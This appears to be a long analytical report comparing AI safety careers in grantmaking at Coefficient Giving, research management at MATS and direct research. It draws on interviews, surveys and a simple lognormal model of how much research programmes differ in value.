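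A colleague who commented on Mendel's post said that without him, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knows those areas much less well. According to the colleague, Mendel wrote better calls for proposals, gave applicants advice that the colleague could not have given, assessed their plans faster, and was a better judge of which proposals were good. Only the last of these benefits depends on identifying the best proposals, so the others would be worth having even if he ranked finished proposals no more accurately than an NIH panel.

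80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers mostly rank proposals using rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, rather than calculation. Calculations help with small questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. In global health, Coefficient requires a grant to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not use this threshold for AI safety, so its grantmakers have no shared unit for judging whether one agenda is worth ten times another.

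A new grantmaker must also beware of adverse selection, because the proposals still looking for money are often ones that other funders turned down for good reason. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each funder rejects one in five of the good ones and four in five of the bad ones. If two funders have independently rejected a proposal, the chance that it is good falls from 50 to about 6 per cent. But a rejection is weak evidence if the funder had no time to read the proposal properly. The grantmaker should therefore find out why the other funders said no, which is easier for someone who knows them.

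A commenter on Mendel's post, who had recently criticised Coefficient and then spoken with it three times, concluded that most of its grantmakers lack a detailed technical understanding of why alignment is difficult and what a solution would need. The commenter thinks Coefficient could fund the kind of work favoured by people who have this understanding, but mostly doesn't. The commenter partly exempts Mendel from this criticism.

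The commenter's explanation is plausible. Most people who talk to a grantmaker want money for something specific, so grantmakers are unlikely to learn much of general use from these conversations. People who understand the hard problems are also often bad at describing the case for experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers may take them less seriously than they deserve. The commenter guesses that a single grantmaker with the right understanding could roughly double the amount of very well-directed money.

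How much this gap in knowledge matters depends on whether Soares is right. If most agendas miss the central problem, hiring ten more grantmakers who share the present team's views would mainly fund more of the wrong research, and one with Soares's views could be worth more than all ten. The gap matters much less if the empirical researchers are right. The commenter is also judging people after three calls, and has a strong view of which research deserves the money.

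Even grantmakers who know their subjects may not compare the subjects with each other. One complaint in a discussion of *some things i noticed while larping as a grantmaker* is that many people work much harder to find the best opportunities within an area than to compare areas. On this view, a grantmaker should worry that her borderline grants in one area are worse than obvious ones in another. If agendas differ in value as much as many safety researchers believe, this habit would waste a great deal, because the best grant in a programme at the 10th percentile of value may be worth less than an ordinary one in a programme at the 90th.

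*What's wrong with grantmaking?* attributes the problem to a lack of strategy. Its author spoke to grantmakers at major funders, found no sign that they assess proposals against an explicit, written plan for winning, and recommends hiring full-time strategists to write one. Berger would probably accept the description of Coefficient but not the complaint. He says Coefficient has no single theory of change for making AI go well, and deliberately supports work that seems useful in many possible futures. That is sensible for a funder who can't tell whether Soares or his critics are right, but a funder who spreads money across agendas gives up much of what it could gain if it knew which one was best.

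### When one funder's judgement covers most of a field

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety through 2024, so an error in its judgement affects the field more than the same error at a small fund. If each funder has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a good agenda, the chance that three funders judging independently all dismiss it is under 3 per cent. Funders who ask the same experts are not independent, though, and three of them may be little better than one.

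Some of the smaller funders have also depended on Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications from many individual researchers. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests that it now gives away little money, probably because Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) stopped supporting it. The reviewer presents this as a guess and invites the fund's staff to correct it.

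A grantmaker's judgement can't always overcome her employer's limits. 80,000 Hours warns that donors may override her or rule out some of her favourite projects, and mentions that Good Ventures once withdrew from several areas Coefficient had been funding. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead Coefficient's technical safety grantmaking, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that Coefficient had to take fewer risks than many of the groups it funded, because so many projects would struggle to find money if it got into serious trouble.

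Large funders can also do harm. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and wanted a public account of what went wrong more than a larger team. Whether the grant did much harm depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which is as hard to establish as the effect of RLHF on the speed of AI progress. Still, the amount of money a grantmaker moves doesn't measure the good it does. More grantmakers help only if they are better than chance at avoiding harmful grants.

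Someone whose views differ from Coefficient's could be especially useful there. Mendel says that his managers trusted him more than he expected and let him act on his own understanding of the research. He adds that the technical strategy is underdeveloped, and that if work seems to an outsider to be missing, it is probably because nobody has had the time to think about it or the expertise to judge it. An engineer who favours a neglected agenda could test this before accepting an offer by naming two or three projects she would want to fund and asking what would stop her.

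### Judging people without a full theory of change

Cotra has given the most detailed public account of how Coefficient chose technical safety grants before Mendel arrived. She joined in 2016 and spent more than six years on research, including forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. She became a grantmaker in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation could no longer pay hundreds of people it had promised money. She made roughly 50 grants in about six weeks. In late 2023 she took charge of technical safety grantmaking, after the previous staff had all left.

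She told 80,000 Hours that most of the technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She called this "totally reasonable", but she wanted a fuller account of which critical problem each line of research addressed, why it had a plausible chance of success, and what success would mean. She said the organisation never had a worked-out strategy of that kind because building one is hard and takes a lot of time.

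During those years the largest funder in AI safety therefore chose people more than programmes. This policy is reasonable for someone who thinks that researchers differ a lot and agendas differ little, or that nobody can yet tell good agendas from bad. It also lets researchers change methods when the first one fails, as people did after trying sparse autoencoders. But if agendas differ vastly and funders can recognise the better ones, the policy wastes much of what a grantmaker could contribute.

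Cotra said the lack of a fuller theory of change was a large part of what kept her out of technical safety grantmaking for a long time, although she was one of the few people outside that team who thought about the subject. She wanted to be able to answer someone who said that interpretability had achieved little in four years. She said it was "emotionally unsatisfying" to reply that it is wise to support a range of things, if that was a big part of her work.

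Cotra also explained the case against funders forming their own views. Working out how interpretability or control fits into a plan takes a great deal of effort, during which little money goes out. Reasonable people will still disagree at the end, so the funder will want to divide its money among agendas anyway, which it could have done at the start by relying on advisers. Cotra had sympathy for this argument but thought doing the work changed the details of her decisions in valuable ways. For instance, it let her help researchers find the best version of their idea. She admitted that she might not be good at defending some of the other benefits.

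As a compromise, she handled renewals and familiar applicants fairly quickly, relying on their research records and whether they seemed to care about the risk of an AI takeover. She saved deeper work for one narrow call for proposals on tests of what AI agents can do. The call described the properties of a good test and repeatedly urged applicants to make their tasks harder and more realistic. It led to $25 million of grants, and a broader companion call led to another $2–3 million.

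Cotra was "pretty happy" with the result. Later events supported her advice on difficulty. By March 2026, according to Berger's letter, METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, was struggling to continue one of its main measurements because AI systems were completing so many of its tasks. Cotra herself raised the objection that, with less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. Nobody tested that alternative, so the benchmark grants show that deep investigation can produce a coherent programme, but not that it was the better use of her time.

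The grants' lack of a theory of change only partly explains why she left. She told 80,000 Hours that her difficulties in 2023 and 2024 had several causes. Karnofsky, the manager with whom she used to argue about the substance of her work, had left. The remaining leaders let her try her approach but had little time to discuss it, and she felt lonely. She also found hiring and managing people hard, partly because her vision was still vague. She took four months off from September 2024, then came back to advise a new director, which she said went really well.

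She described her wish to get to the bottom of things as "an uneasy fit with grantmaking", and said she would probably apply to a safety research group if she were starting again. She later joined METR, whose work is narrower than Coefficient's but where she had expected to go deeper. Her experience is better evidence of who will enjoy grantmaking than of how much good it does.

Mendel was also a researcher who liked odd mathematical theory and irregular hours, and he enjoys grantmaking more than he expected. He spends much of his time talking to researchers. Colleagues often handle the parts of a large grant that need no technical knowledge, such as checking whether an organisation has a good board, which gives him more time to think about which agendas are promising. His account suggests that Coefficient now pays more attention to agendas than it did in the years Cotra described, although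 the 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours still treats judging people as central to the work.

An engineer who can't tell whether she would react like Cotra or like Mendel may be able to find out through a short fellowship. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises one on Mendel's team, in which fellows investigate grants with a mentor, pitch neglected work to researchers and help write calls for proposals. A few months of this would show her how it feels to recommend spending a million dollars on an agenda she only partly understands.

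## The research manager who supports many safety projects

A grantmaker at Coefficient can turn down an agenda she thinks is worthless, but a research manager at MATS normally helps with whatever her fellows and their mentors are working on. MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones for about three months. As *What I like about MATS and research management* explains, fellows who meet a minimum standard can then continue for another six or twelve months. By default, a mentor and a fellow meet for half an hour a week and discuss only the research, and the manager helps with almost everything else.

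### A manager's week

Cameron Holmes, in *About my Job*, describes managing researchers for MATS in London in 2025. Each week Holmes met every fellow for about half an hour. They discussed progress and well-being, planned experiments, looked for weaknesses in proposals, set goals and decided what to ask the mentor. Holmes then spent about another hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and arranging access to computing power. Managers also summarise progress for mentors, who can then spend their meetings on the research.

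Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, says each manager supports about six fellows. By Holmes's figures, supporting six fellows takes about nine hours a week. Managers also organise events and run internal projects, and senior ones lead up to four other managers. Holmes, who was a senior manager, spent less than half the week on direct research management. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said he expected 120 fellows and 50 to 60 mentors that summer. At that ratio, a manager with six fellows would work with two or three mentors.

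Managers elsewhere have more fellows. GovAI advertises one post with about 10 (*DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*) and another with about 15 (*Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*). Räuker and Futerman report that managers at the 2023 ERA fellowship in Cambridge spent 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each fellow. At 4.5 hours each, 15 fellows would take 67.5 hours a week, so a manager with that many has to ration her help.

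The mentor guides the research, but a manager can still affect its quality. Holmes tried to challenge fellows' plans and theories of change, and warns that a manager who gives plenty of support but little criticism early on can let a fellow waste time on uninformative experiments. Holmes found that challenging fellows didn't always take deep technical knowledge, although a broad understanding of the field was important. A manager can also interfere too much. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* describes a manager whose team dislikes being asked for written goals every morning, a report every evening and slides for each weekly meeting.

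In May 2026, a researcher who had managed six groups on another fellowship recommended the job as a three-month contract for people who have published research but don't yet have a full-time post. The manager would look after five research groups, each with one mentor and three or four fellows, and meet 15 to 20 possible future collaborators. Joining five such projects as a researcher would take more than a year. The recommendation is openly one-sided and barely covers the drawbacks, which include neglecting one's own research and the emotional strain of managing people. But for an engineer who can't decide between research agendas, three months with five groups could be a quick way to compare them. She would probably learn more about how well each group works than about whether its theory of change is right.

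### What is known about managers' effect on research

MATS surveyed fellows and mentors about its 2023–24 winter programme. The median fellow reported that research management helped them get 10 per cent more done and gain 10 productive hours, and valued the help at $1,000. The median mentor also reported getting 10 per cent more done, but said they gained 4 productive hours and valued the help at $3,000.

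The fellows' answers are somewhat inconsistent. Their monthly stipend assumed 160 hours of work, so 10 hours is about 6 per cent of one month and an even smaller share of the whole programme. Fellows may have been counting better decisions as well as saved time, or they may have been guessing.

The dollar figures are also low compared with a manager's pay. Six fellows at $1,000 and three mentors at $3,000 come to $15,000 a programme, or $45,000 for three programmes a year. MATS now offers research managers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. This comparison is probably unfair to managers, because medians don't reflect the largest benefits, fellows may not have counted benefits to anyone else, and managers do other work too. But it doesn't support the claim that the job is obviously good value for money.

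Filan cites an average gain of 18 per cent for fellows. At that rate, six fellows would together gain about as much output as one extra fellow produces, which he calls "plausible but not obvious". The median gain could be lower than the average. If nine fellows gain 10 per cent and one gains 100 per cent, the median is 10 per cent and the average is 19. A former fellow commented under Filan's post, which was recruiting new managers, that having a manager had improved their productivity and later prospects by more than 100 per cent.

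All these figures are people's guesses about how they would have done without a manager. ERA's fellows also rated their managers highly in an anonymous survey, but Räuker and Futerman warn that more critical fellows may not have replied. Nobody appears to have compared the research of fellows who had a manager with that of similar fellows without one.

Suppose managers raise output by 18 per cent, and the standard deviation of fellows' output is as large as the average. For such a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, MATS would need about 970 fellows, half of them without a manager, which is about eight programmes of 120 fellows. If a few fellows produce most of the valuable research, as people who believe in heavy tails expect, MATS would need even more.

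Better evidence comes from settings other than research. *How do you find a good manager?* reports an experiment that repeatedly assigned managers to teams at random. Good managers affected a team's performance about twice as much as good workers did. People who put themselves forward to lead did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their social skills. But the experiment did not measure research output, and a manager at MATS mostly coaches individuals rather than teams. Evidence on managing research has been scarce even in established sciences. The Sloan Foundation (2023) gave $883,622 for what it called the first large-scale, methodologically rigorous survey of management in research laboratories.

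### Is the field short of managers?

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports Kidd's view that research management seems to be "a substantial bottleneck". The job requires interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with safety research, and most people who know the research would rather do it than manage it. Kidd's organisation, MATS, hires research managers, and 80,000 Hours helps people find jobs in the field, so both have an interest in attracting applicants. Kidd is still well placed to know whether MATS struggles to fill these posts, but its experience is weaker evidence about the whole field.

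Kidd made a more limited claim in his interview that month. MATS divides technical staff into "connectors", who start new lines of research, "iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments, and "amplifiers", such as research managers, who help other people work well. Kidd said most organisations still mainly want iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff most want amplifiers. He expects amplifiers to become the most wanted overall within a year or two, but this depends on how fast he thinks AI will take over technical work.

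MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a different shortage. Technical organisations mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation with money to spare may still hire only people who need little supervision. A research manager at MATS can't do much about this directly, because supervising the research is mostly the mentor's job. She can save the mentor some time, but the median mentor in the earlier survey reported gaining only four hours.

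The interviewees also wanted more amplifiers, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not specifically checked.

In the comments on that earlier report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team then considered managers its most important hire, and wanted people with experience of a research or engineering environment. Another commenter pointed out that one manager makes room for another 5 to 10 iterators. An organisation can therefore value its next manager more than its next researcher and still need far more researchers than managers.

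Two organisations that train people for AI safety work counted more than 20 research fellowships in 2026, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year. They found only about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows. They had a reason to emphasise this gap, because they were launching a residency for programme managers, organisers and other generalists.

These counts are weak evidence of a shortage. They work out to seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow, but the same organisations estimated that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other jobs, so the mix of training places may roughly match the mix of existing jobs. The organisations' account of recruitment is more informative, though it relies on experience and anecdotes. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may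 attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the main requirements.

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, published in July 2026, cites two surveys in which organisations found it hardest to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officers and senior programme or people managers. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job. This suggests a shortage of people who can run organisations and large projects, which is different work from coaching six fellows.

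These shortages, like Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers, matter to the engineer only if she can fill the vacant post. If she can already supervise other people's research, she may be more useful in a senior research post than as a manager at MATS. If she is good with people but has never led research, she may still qualify for the MATS job, which requires only two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, mentoring or technical research.

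### Supporting an agenda and setting one

"Research manager" can also mean someone who decides what to research. 80,000 Hours once described the role mainly as support for researchers, much like operations work. A forum user, anon_ea, objected that a head of research can change the direction of a whole organisation, and gave Jade Leung at GovAI as a likely example (*All of anon_ea's Comments + Replies*). anon_ea also quoted Jess Whittlestone, a researcher who thought she might do more good by building a team with a shared strategy than through her own research.

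Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed and promised to clarify the description. 80,000 Hours' *Research management* now says that some managers help set an organisation's strategy, usually after working as researchers.

The two jobs can have effects of very different sizes. Suppose ten people work on an agenda worth 1 unit per person each year. A supporting manager who makes them all 18 per cent more productive adds 1.8 units a year. A head of research who moves them to an agenda worth 5 units per person adds 40. But if she mistakenly moves a team from the better agenda to the worse one, she loses 40. Like a DARPA programme manager, she therefore depends on accurate judgement, while the supporting manager can be useful without knowing which agenda is better.

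Many jobs fall in between. One researcher at OpenAI says most managers there spend a few hours a month learning about each person's project, guide it lightly and veto terrible ideas. At ERA, managers helped hire fellows and refine their proposals, but the fellowship didn't favour any particular agenda and gave little thought to how the projects fitted together.

At MATS, the mentors largely determine the agendas, and the programme's leaders choose the mentors with advice from 20 to 40 senior researchers and others in the field. Filan has helped run that selection process, which may have given him more influence over agendas than his weekly meetings with fellows. The engineer should ask any employer which people can stop a project or move staff to another one, because she can't tell from the job title.

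### Why serving many projects spreads a manager's bets

Suppose one agenda in ten is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. A researcher who does a tenth of the work on one agenda has a 10 per cent chance of adding 10 units, so her expected contribution is 1 unit. A manager who does a hundredth of the work on each of ten agendas also has an expected contribution of 1 unit. But the researcher has a 90 per cent chance of contributing nothing, while the manager's chance of that is about 35 per cent.

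Supporting many projects therefore makes a manager's contribution more reliable, but not larger on average. That reliability may matter a lot to someone who would hate to spend ten years on a dead end, but it matters less to the world, because a field is already diversified if its researchers each choose a different agenda. If harmful agendas are common, a manager who supports many agendas is also more likely to help some of the harmful ones.

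The bets also have to be independent. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued for pursuing agendas "with decorrelated failure modes", meaning that they should fail for different reasons. A manager whose six fellows all relied on sparse autoencoders in 2024 would in effect have made one large bet. Interpretability accounted for 52 per cent of fellows' presentations in MATS's winter programme of 2023–24, and MATS planned to reduce that share.

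By January 2026, Kidd put the programme at about 26 per cent interpretability, 27 per cent evaluations, 18 per cent oversight and control, 12 per cent agency research (including agent foundations), 10 per cent governance and 9 per cent security. He compared MATS to an index fund, which buys a little of everything in a market, but the programme's mix depends heavily on what its advisers rate highly. MATS adds some mentors for diversity because it thinks the advisers may share biases. If Soares is right that most agendas miss the central problem, and the advisers have mostly chosen those agendas, a manager could help dozens of projects that all fail for the same reason.

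The fellows one manager supports also cover a narrower range of research than the whole programme. She works with two or three mentors at a time, so she might spend a year entirely on evaluations. Over several years she would probably work on more agendas, though some mentors return. Seven of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had taught on an earlier programme.

Fellows who move to another agenda also keep the skills they learned, much as interpretability researchers did when they moved on from sparse autoencoders. MATS has not measured how much of this learning comes from managers rather than mentors.

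## How doubt about the differences changes the worth of each role

An engineer choosing between research, research management and grantmaking doesn't know how widely safety programmes differ in value, or how well she could pick the better ones. A small model can show how much each doubt should matter to her. The model is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has measured its inputs.

### What choosing well is worth

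Suppose the values of research programmes follow a lognormal distribution with spread σ. Someone ranks the programmes by estimates with accuracy ρ and picks only from the top fraction q. On average, the programmes she picks are worth

Φ(ρσ − z) / q

times as much as the average programme. Here z is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the middle of the estimates, and it is 1.28 when q is a tenth.

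If a programme's estimate is one standard deviation above the middle, its true value is on average only ρ standard deviations above the middle on the logarithmic scale, because part of the high estimate is error. One standard deviation of true value is σ on that scale, so each extra standard deviation in the estimate multiplies expected value by e^(ρσ). Weighting each programme by its value therefore moves the bell curve of estimates up by ρσ standard deviations, and the share of all value above the cut-off is Φ(ρσ − z). Dividing this by q, the share of programmes above the cut-off, gives the multiplier.

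If she picks from the top tenth with an accuracy of 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.5 when σ is 0.5, 2.2 when σ is 1, and 3.9 when σ is 2.

Spread and accuracy appear in the formula only as a product. A σ of 2 with an accuracy of 0.25 gives the same multiplier as a σ of 1 with an accuracy of 0.5. Someone who doubts that programmes differ much should therefore act the same way as someone who doubts that anyone can tell which are better.

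Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, found the same pattern for companies deciding which product changes to make. Their main model uses bell curves for both values and errors, so a change can also do harm. The expected gain from choosing is proportional to ρσ. They also show that a bias shared by all the estimates makes no difference, so an engineer who overrates every safety programme by the same factor will still rank them correctly.

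Liu and Chamberlain warn that better estimates may not reliably improve the results of an organisation that picks only a few options. The warning applies strongly to a researcher, who picks one programme at a time. With a σ of 2 and an accuracy of 0.5, her programme's expected value is 3.9 times the average, but it has about a 56 per cent chance of being worth less than the average.

So far the model has treated spread and accuracy as separate, but they are probably linked, because it is harder to rank things that are nearly alike. Suppose the typical error in her estimates stays the same whatever the spread, and her accuracy is 0.5 when σ is 1. Her accuracy then falls to 0.28 if σ is 0.5 and rises to 0.76 if σ is 2. The multipliers for σ of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1.3, 2.2 and 5.9, so a change of mind about the spread matters more than it did in the first set of figures.

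A reader of the EA Forum post *How much do you believe your results* extended this argument, saying that fat tails should make choosing easy because errors that follow a bell curve can hardly hide an option ten standard deviations better than the mean. This holds if errors add a fixed amount to each estimate. But a commenter on *Charity evaluators*, which presents an early model of what such evaluators are worth, pointed out that people sometimes revise estimates of impact down by several orders of magnitude. Errors of that kind multiply the estimate and can make an ordinary programme look like an extreme one.

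### The jobs side by side

The unit for comparing the jobs is what one more researcher adds in a year by joining an average programme. A researcher who picks her programme from the tenth she judges best, with an accuracy of 0.5, adds 1.5, 2.2 or 3.9 units a year, depending on the spread in value between programmes.

If a research manager makes 20 researchers 10 per cent more productive, and their projects are of average value overall, she adds 2 units of value, where one unit is what one researcher produces on an average project. This holds however much the projects differ in value, because the good and bad ones average out.

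Assume also that a grantmaker steers 100 researcher-years a year. At $300,000 each, that would cost $30 million, which is Muehlhauser's estimate for a new grantmaker's first year. She has an accuracy of 0.5 and replaces someone with an accuracy of 0.4. If σ is 1, she raises the multiplier from about 1.89 to 2.17, which adds 28 units over 100 researcher-years.

Grantmakers may also release money that would otherwise go unspent. Suppose doing the work a year sooner adds a fifth to its value. A grantmaker with an accuracy of 0.5 who funds 100 researcher-years a year sooner then adds a fifth of what those researcher-years would otherwise be worth.

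| Job | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who picks from the top tenth | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Research manager | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grantmaker who chooses better than her predecessor | 0 | 11 | 28 | 74 |
| Grantmaker who releases idle money | 20 | 30 | 43 | 78 |

The researcher's role becomes worth more than the manager's when ρσ passes 0.44. With an accuracy (ρ) of 0.5, this happens at a σ of about 0.9. With an accuracy of 0.1, about what review scores achieved among funded NIH grants, σ would have to be 4.4. An engineer who thinks that σ is 2 but that nobody can judge safety agendas with an accuracy above 0.1 should prefer the management job.

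If all programmes are equally valuable, the grantmaker who chooses better between them adds nothing by doing so, while the one who releases idle money still adds 20 units. Someone who doubts that programmes differ much in value therefore has good reason to ask a funder whether it has money waiting for staff to spend it or already has enough staff.

The grantmaker's figures are much larger than the others mainly because she steers so much work. They also depend on her being slightly more accurate than her predecessor. If their accuracies were swapped, she would lose 11, 28 or 74 units. A larger spread increases her gain if she is the more accurate of the two, and her loss if she is not. If she were equally likely to be better or worse than her predecessor by 0.1, her expected gain from choosing would be close to zero even with a σ of 2.

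A government programme manager is in a similar position, but often has less freedom. In AI Forge, for example, the White House has already picked the three research areas. Suppose σ is 1 overall, and half the variance in the logarithm of value is between areas and half is within them. For a manager who can't move money between areas, σ is only about 0.7. With the same accuracies and the same 100 researcher-years, her better choices add about 18 units, compared with 28 for a grantmaker who can fund any area.

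Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because a grantmaker's choices are worth nothing unless someone does the research. The comparison also favours the researcher and the research manager in one respect, because they get credit for everything they do, while the grantmaker who chooses better gets credit only for her advantage over the person she replaces.

If another applicant would have done the research job 80 per cent as well, the researcher's own contribution at a σ of 2 falls from 3.9 to about 0.8 units, unless that applicant finds equally useful work elsewhere. The manager still adds 2 units if her post would have stayed empty. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* suggests that people with a talent for research are overrepresented in the field, leaving fewer candidates for other jobs. The claim rests partly on conversations with what the post calls a very small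 number of people. Still, the strength of the next applicant can easily matter more than σ, and an employer can often say roughly how strong that applicant is.

### When she is unsure how wide the spread is

Few people have a firm belief about σ. Suppose the engineer gives a 20 per cent chance to a σ of 2 and an 80 per cent chance to a σ of 0.5. The grantmaker's gain from better choices is then

0.2 × 74 + 0.8 × 11,

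or about 24 units. Over 60 per cent of this comes from the possibility that she considers unlikely. She can think that safety programmes probably differ only modestly and still base much of her decision on the chance that they don't.

Under the same beliefs, the researcher's expected value is 1.99 units, almost the same as the manager's 2.0. The researcher's is higher only if the chance of the wide spread is above about 21 per cent. The evidence on safety programmes is not precise enough to distinguish a 15 per cent chance from a 25 per cent chance, so on these assumptions the engineer should choose between the two jobs on other grounds.

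This near-tie also depends on the assumption that the average value of a programme is the same whether the spread is narrow or wide. She might think instead that the *median* value is the same in both cases. With a σ of 2, a few enormously valuable programmes pull the average up to about 7.4 times the median, compared with 1.1 times when σ is 0.5.

Measured in researcher-years on a median programme, the researcher's expected contribution is then about 7.1 and the manager's about 4.8. Both roles are worth more if the spread is wide, so that possibility accounts for more than 20 per cent of each figure, even though its probability is only 20 per cent. She should hold the average fixed if she began with a rough idea of how much all safety research together reduces risk, and the median fixed if she began by judging the value of ordinary projects she knows well.

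She may also doubt her own judgement. If there is a 50% chance that she would choose better than the person she replaces, and otherwise she would do equally well, the grantmaker's 24 units become 12, which is still six times what the manager adds. The grantmaking job looks better than the other two across a wide range of beliefs, as long as she would steer 100 researcher-years and would not choose worse than the person she replaces.

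### Crowded programmes

The model assumes that each extra researcher adds as much as the last, which may not hold. As an extreme example, a reader of *Charity evaluators* pointed out that a charity a thousand times as cost-effective as the best one known isn't much use if it can only take a single dollar.

Safety programmes can usually take more than one person, but those that look most promising attract the most applicants. Suppose the value of a programme grows with the square root of its staff, and the programmes in the top tenth have four times as many people as the average. One more researcher there adds half as much as she would in an equally promising programme of average size. Her contributions of 1.5, 2.2 and 3.9 units then fall to about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9, and the manager contributes more than she does at all three spreads.

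This correction applies only if she ranked programmes by their average value, without allowing for crowding. She could allow for it fairly easily by asking what a team would do with one more person and comparing that with what the team has achieved so far.

A grantmaker's own funding also adds to the crowding. If she puts all 100 researcher-years into a programme that has 25 people, then under the square-root rule she gets only about 62 per cent of the value she would get if every addition were worth as much as the first extra person. Dividing them equally among five such programmes raises this to about 85 per cent. But she may not have five programmes she likes equally well, in which case dividing them means funding weaker ones.

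Her better judgement adds more when she can be more selective. If she funds half the proposals she sees, it adds only about 4, 7 or 11 units, compared with 11, 28 or 74 if she funds a tenth. A funder therefore gains less from an excellent judge when it has more money than good proposals. It may do better to hire someone who can get more people to apply, which is what Mendel spends most of his time doing.

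### Personal fit

People aren't equally productive in every programme. Suppose the engineer's productivity across programmes also follows a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. She is then about 1.6 times as productive in a programme that suits her one standard deviation better. Suppose also that she knows how well each programme would suit her, and that fit is independent of a programme's value. She can then rank programmes by value and fit combined, and the same formula applies with √((ρσ)² + 0.5²) in place of ρσ.

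| σ | Choosing by value | Choosing by fit | Choosing by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

If the researcher ignores the value of programmes and goes where she would work best, she loses very little when σ is 0.5 but half of what she could achieve when σ is 2. When σ is 1, the value of a programme and how well she would work there are equally useful in choosing. If she chooses by both, she also achieves more than the manager at every spread in the table, although the comparison is fair only if the manager has no special talent for managing.

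The assumption that she knows her fit is optimistic. A newcomer who has never tried theoretical research may be badly wrong about whether she would be good at it. But she can usually learn more from a three-month project about her own productivity than about the value of an agenda, so it makes sense to give fit a good deal of weight.

Past experience is one part of fit that researchers have measured on a large scale. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied how far scientists and inventors move from their earlier work. According to Nature Asia's summary (2025), the study covered 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. Papers further from their authors' previous fields were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most-cited 5 per cent. The pattern held across fields, career stages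 and funding contexts.

Papers on COVID-19 generally had more impact because people urgently wanted the information, but the impact was smaller the further researchers had moved from their own fields. An engineer who leaves computer security for the philosophy of agency because she thinks it is more valuable might be right about the topic and still achieve less by moving. This pattern doesn't show that moving itself causes the whole loss of impact, since people who move may differ from those who stay.

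### How firm is the manager's figure?

The manager's contribution appears unaffected by the spread partly because, in the model, she gets average projects while the researcher chooses her programme. But a manager can choose her employer too. If she picks a team from the top tenth as accurately as the researcher picks a programme, her 2 units become 3.0, 4.3 or 7.8, depending on the spread. That is twice what the researcher achieves at every spread, because the same multiplier applies to both. The ranking of the two jobs changes with σ only if the manager has to take whatever projects come along.

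A manager who works on a single programme picked at random still adds 2 units on average, but if her programme has the median value, she adds about 1.8 units when σ is 0.5, 1.2 when it is 1 and 0.3 when it is 2.

The assumed gain of 10 per cent matches what the median MATS fellow reported, but nobody has tested it. A MATS manager also supports about six fellows rather than 20. With six, the same gain adds 0.6 units, which is less than the researcher adds even if all programmes are equally valuable. The table shows how much more productive a manager would have to make each person to add as much as the researcher.

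| σ | With 20 researchers | With 6 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 8% | about 25% |
| 1 | about 11% | about 36% |
| 2 | about 19% | about 65% |

Coaching could plausibly produce an 8 per cent gain, but a 65 per cent gain for every fellow is hard to believe. To justify taking a job coaching six people, an engineer would therefore have to believe that research programmes differ little in value and be unusually confident in her coaching. Otherwise she would need another reason to take the job, such as that the post would stay empty without her.

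The manager's role is worth even less if some programmes are harmful. A lognormal distribution leaves these out because it has no negative values, but Liu and Chamberlain's bell curve can include them. If the average programme does as much harm as good, a manager who makes average projects 10 per cent more productive achieves nothing. Someone who picks from the tenth of programmes that look best, with an accuracy of 0.5, still finds programmes that average 0.88 standard deviations above zero.

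The value of recruiting researchers depends on the average in the same way. Asya, who funds training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, describes the multiplier argument, that people nearly double their lifetime impact if they spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on safety for the rest of the friend's career. The argument depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and on how easily they can persuade people as talented as they are.

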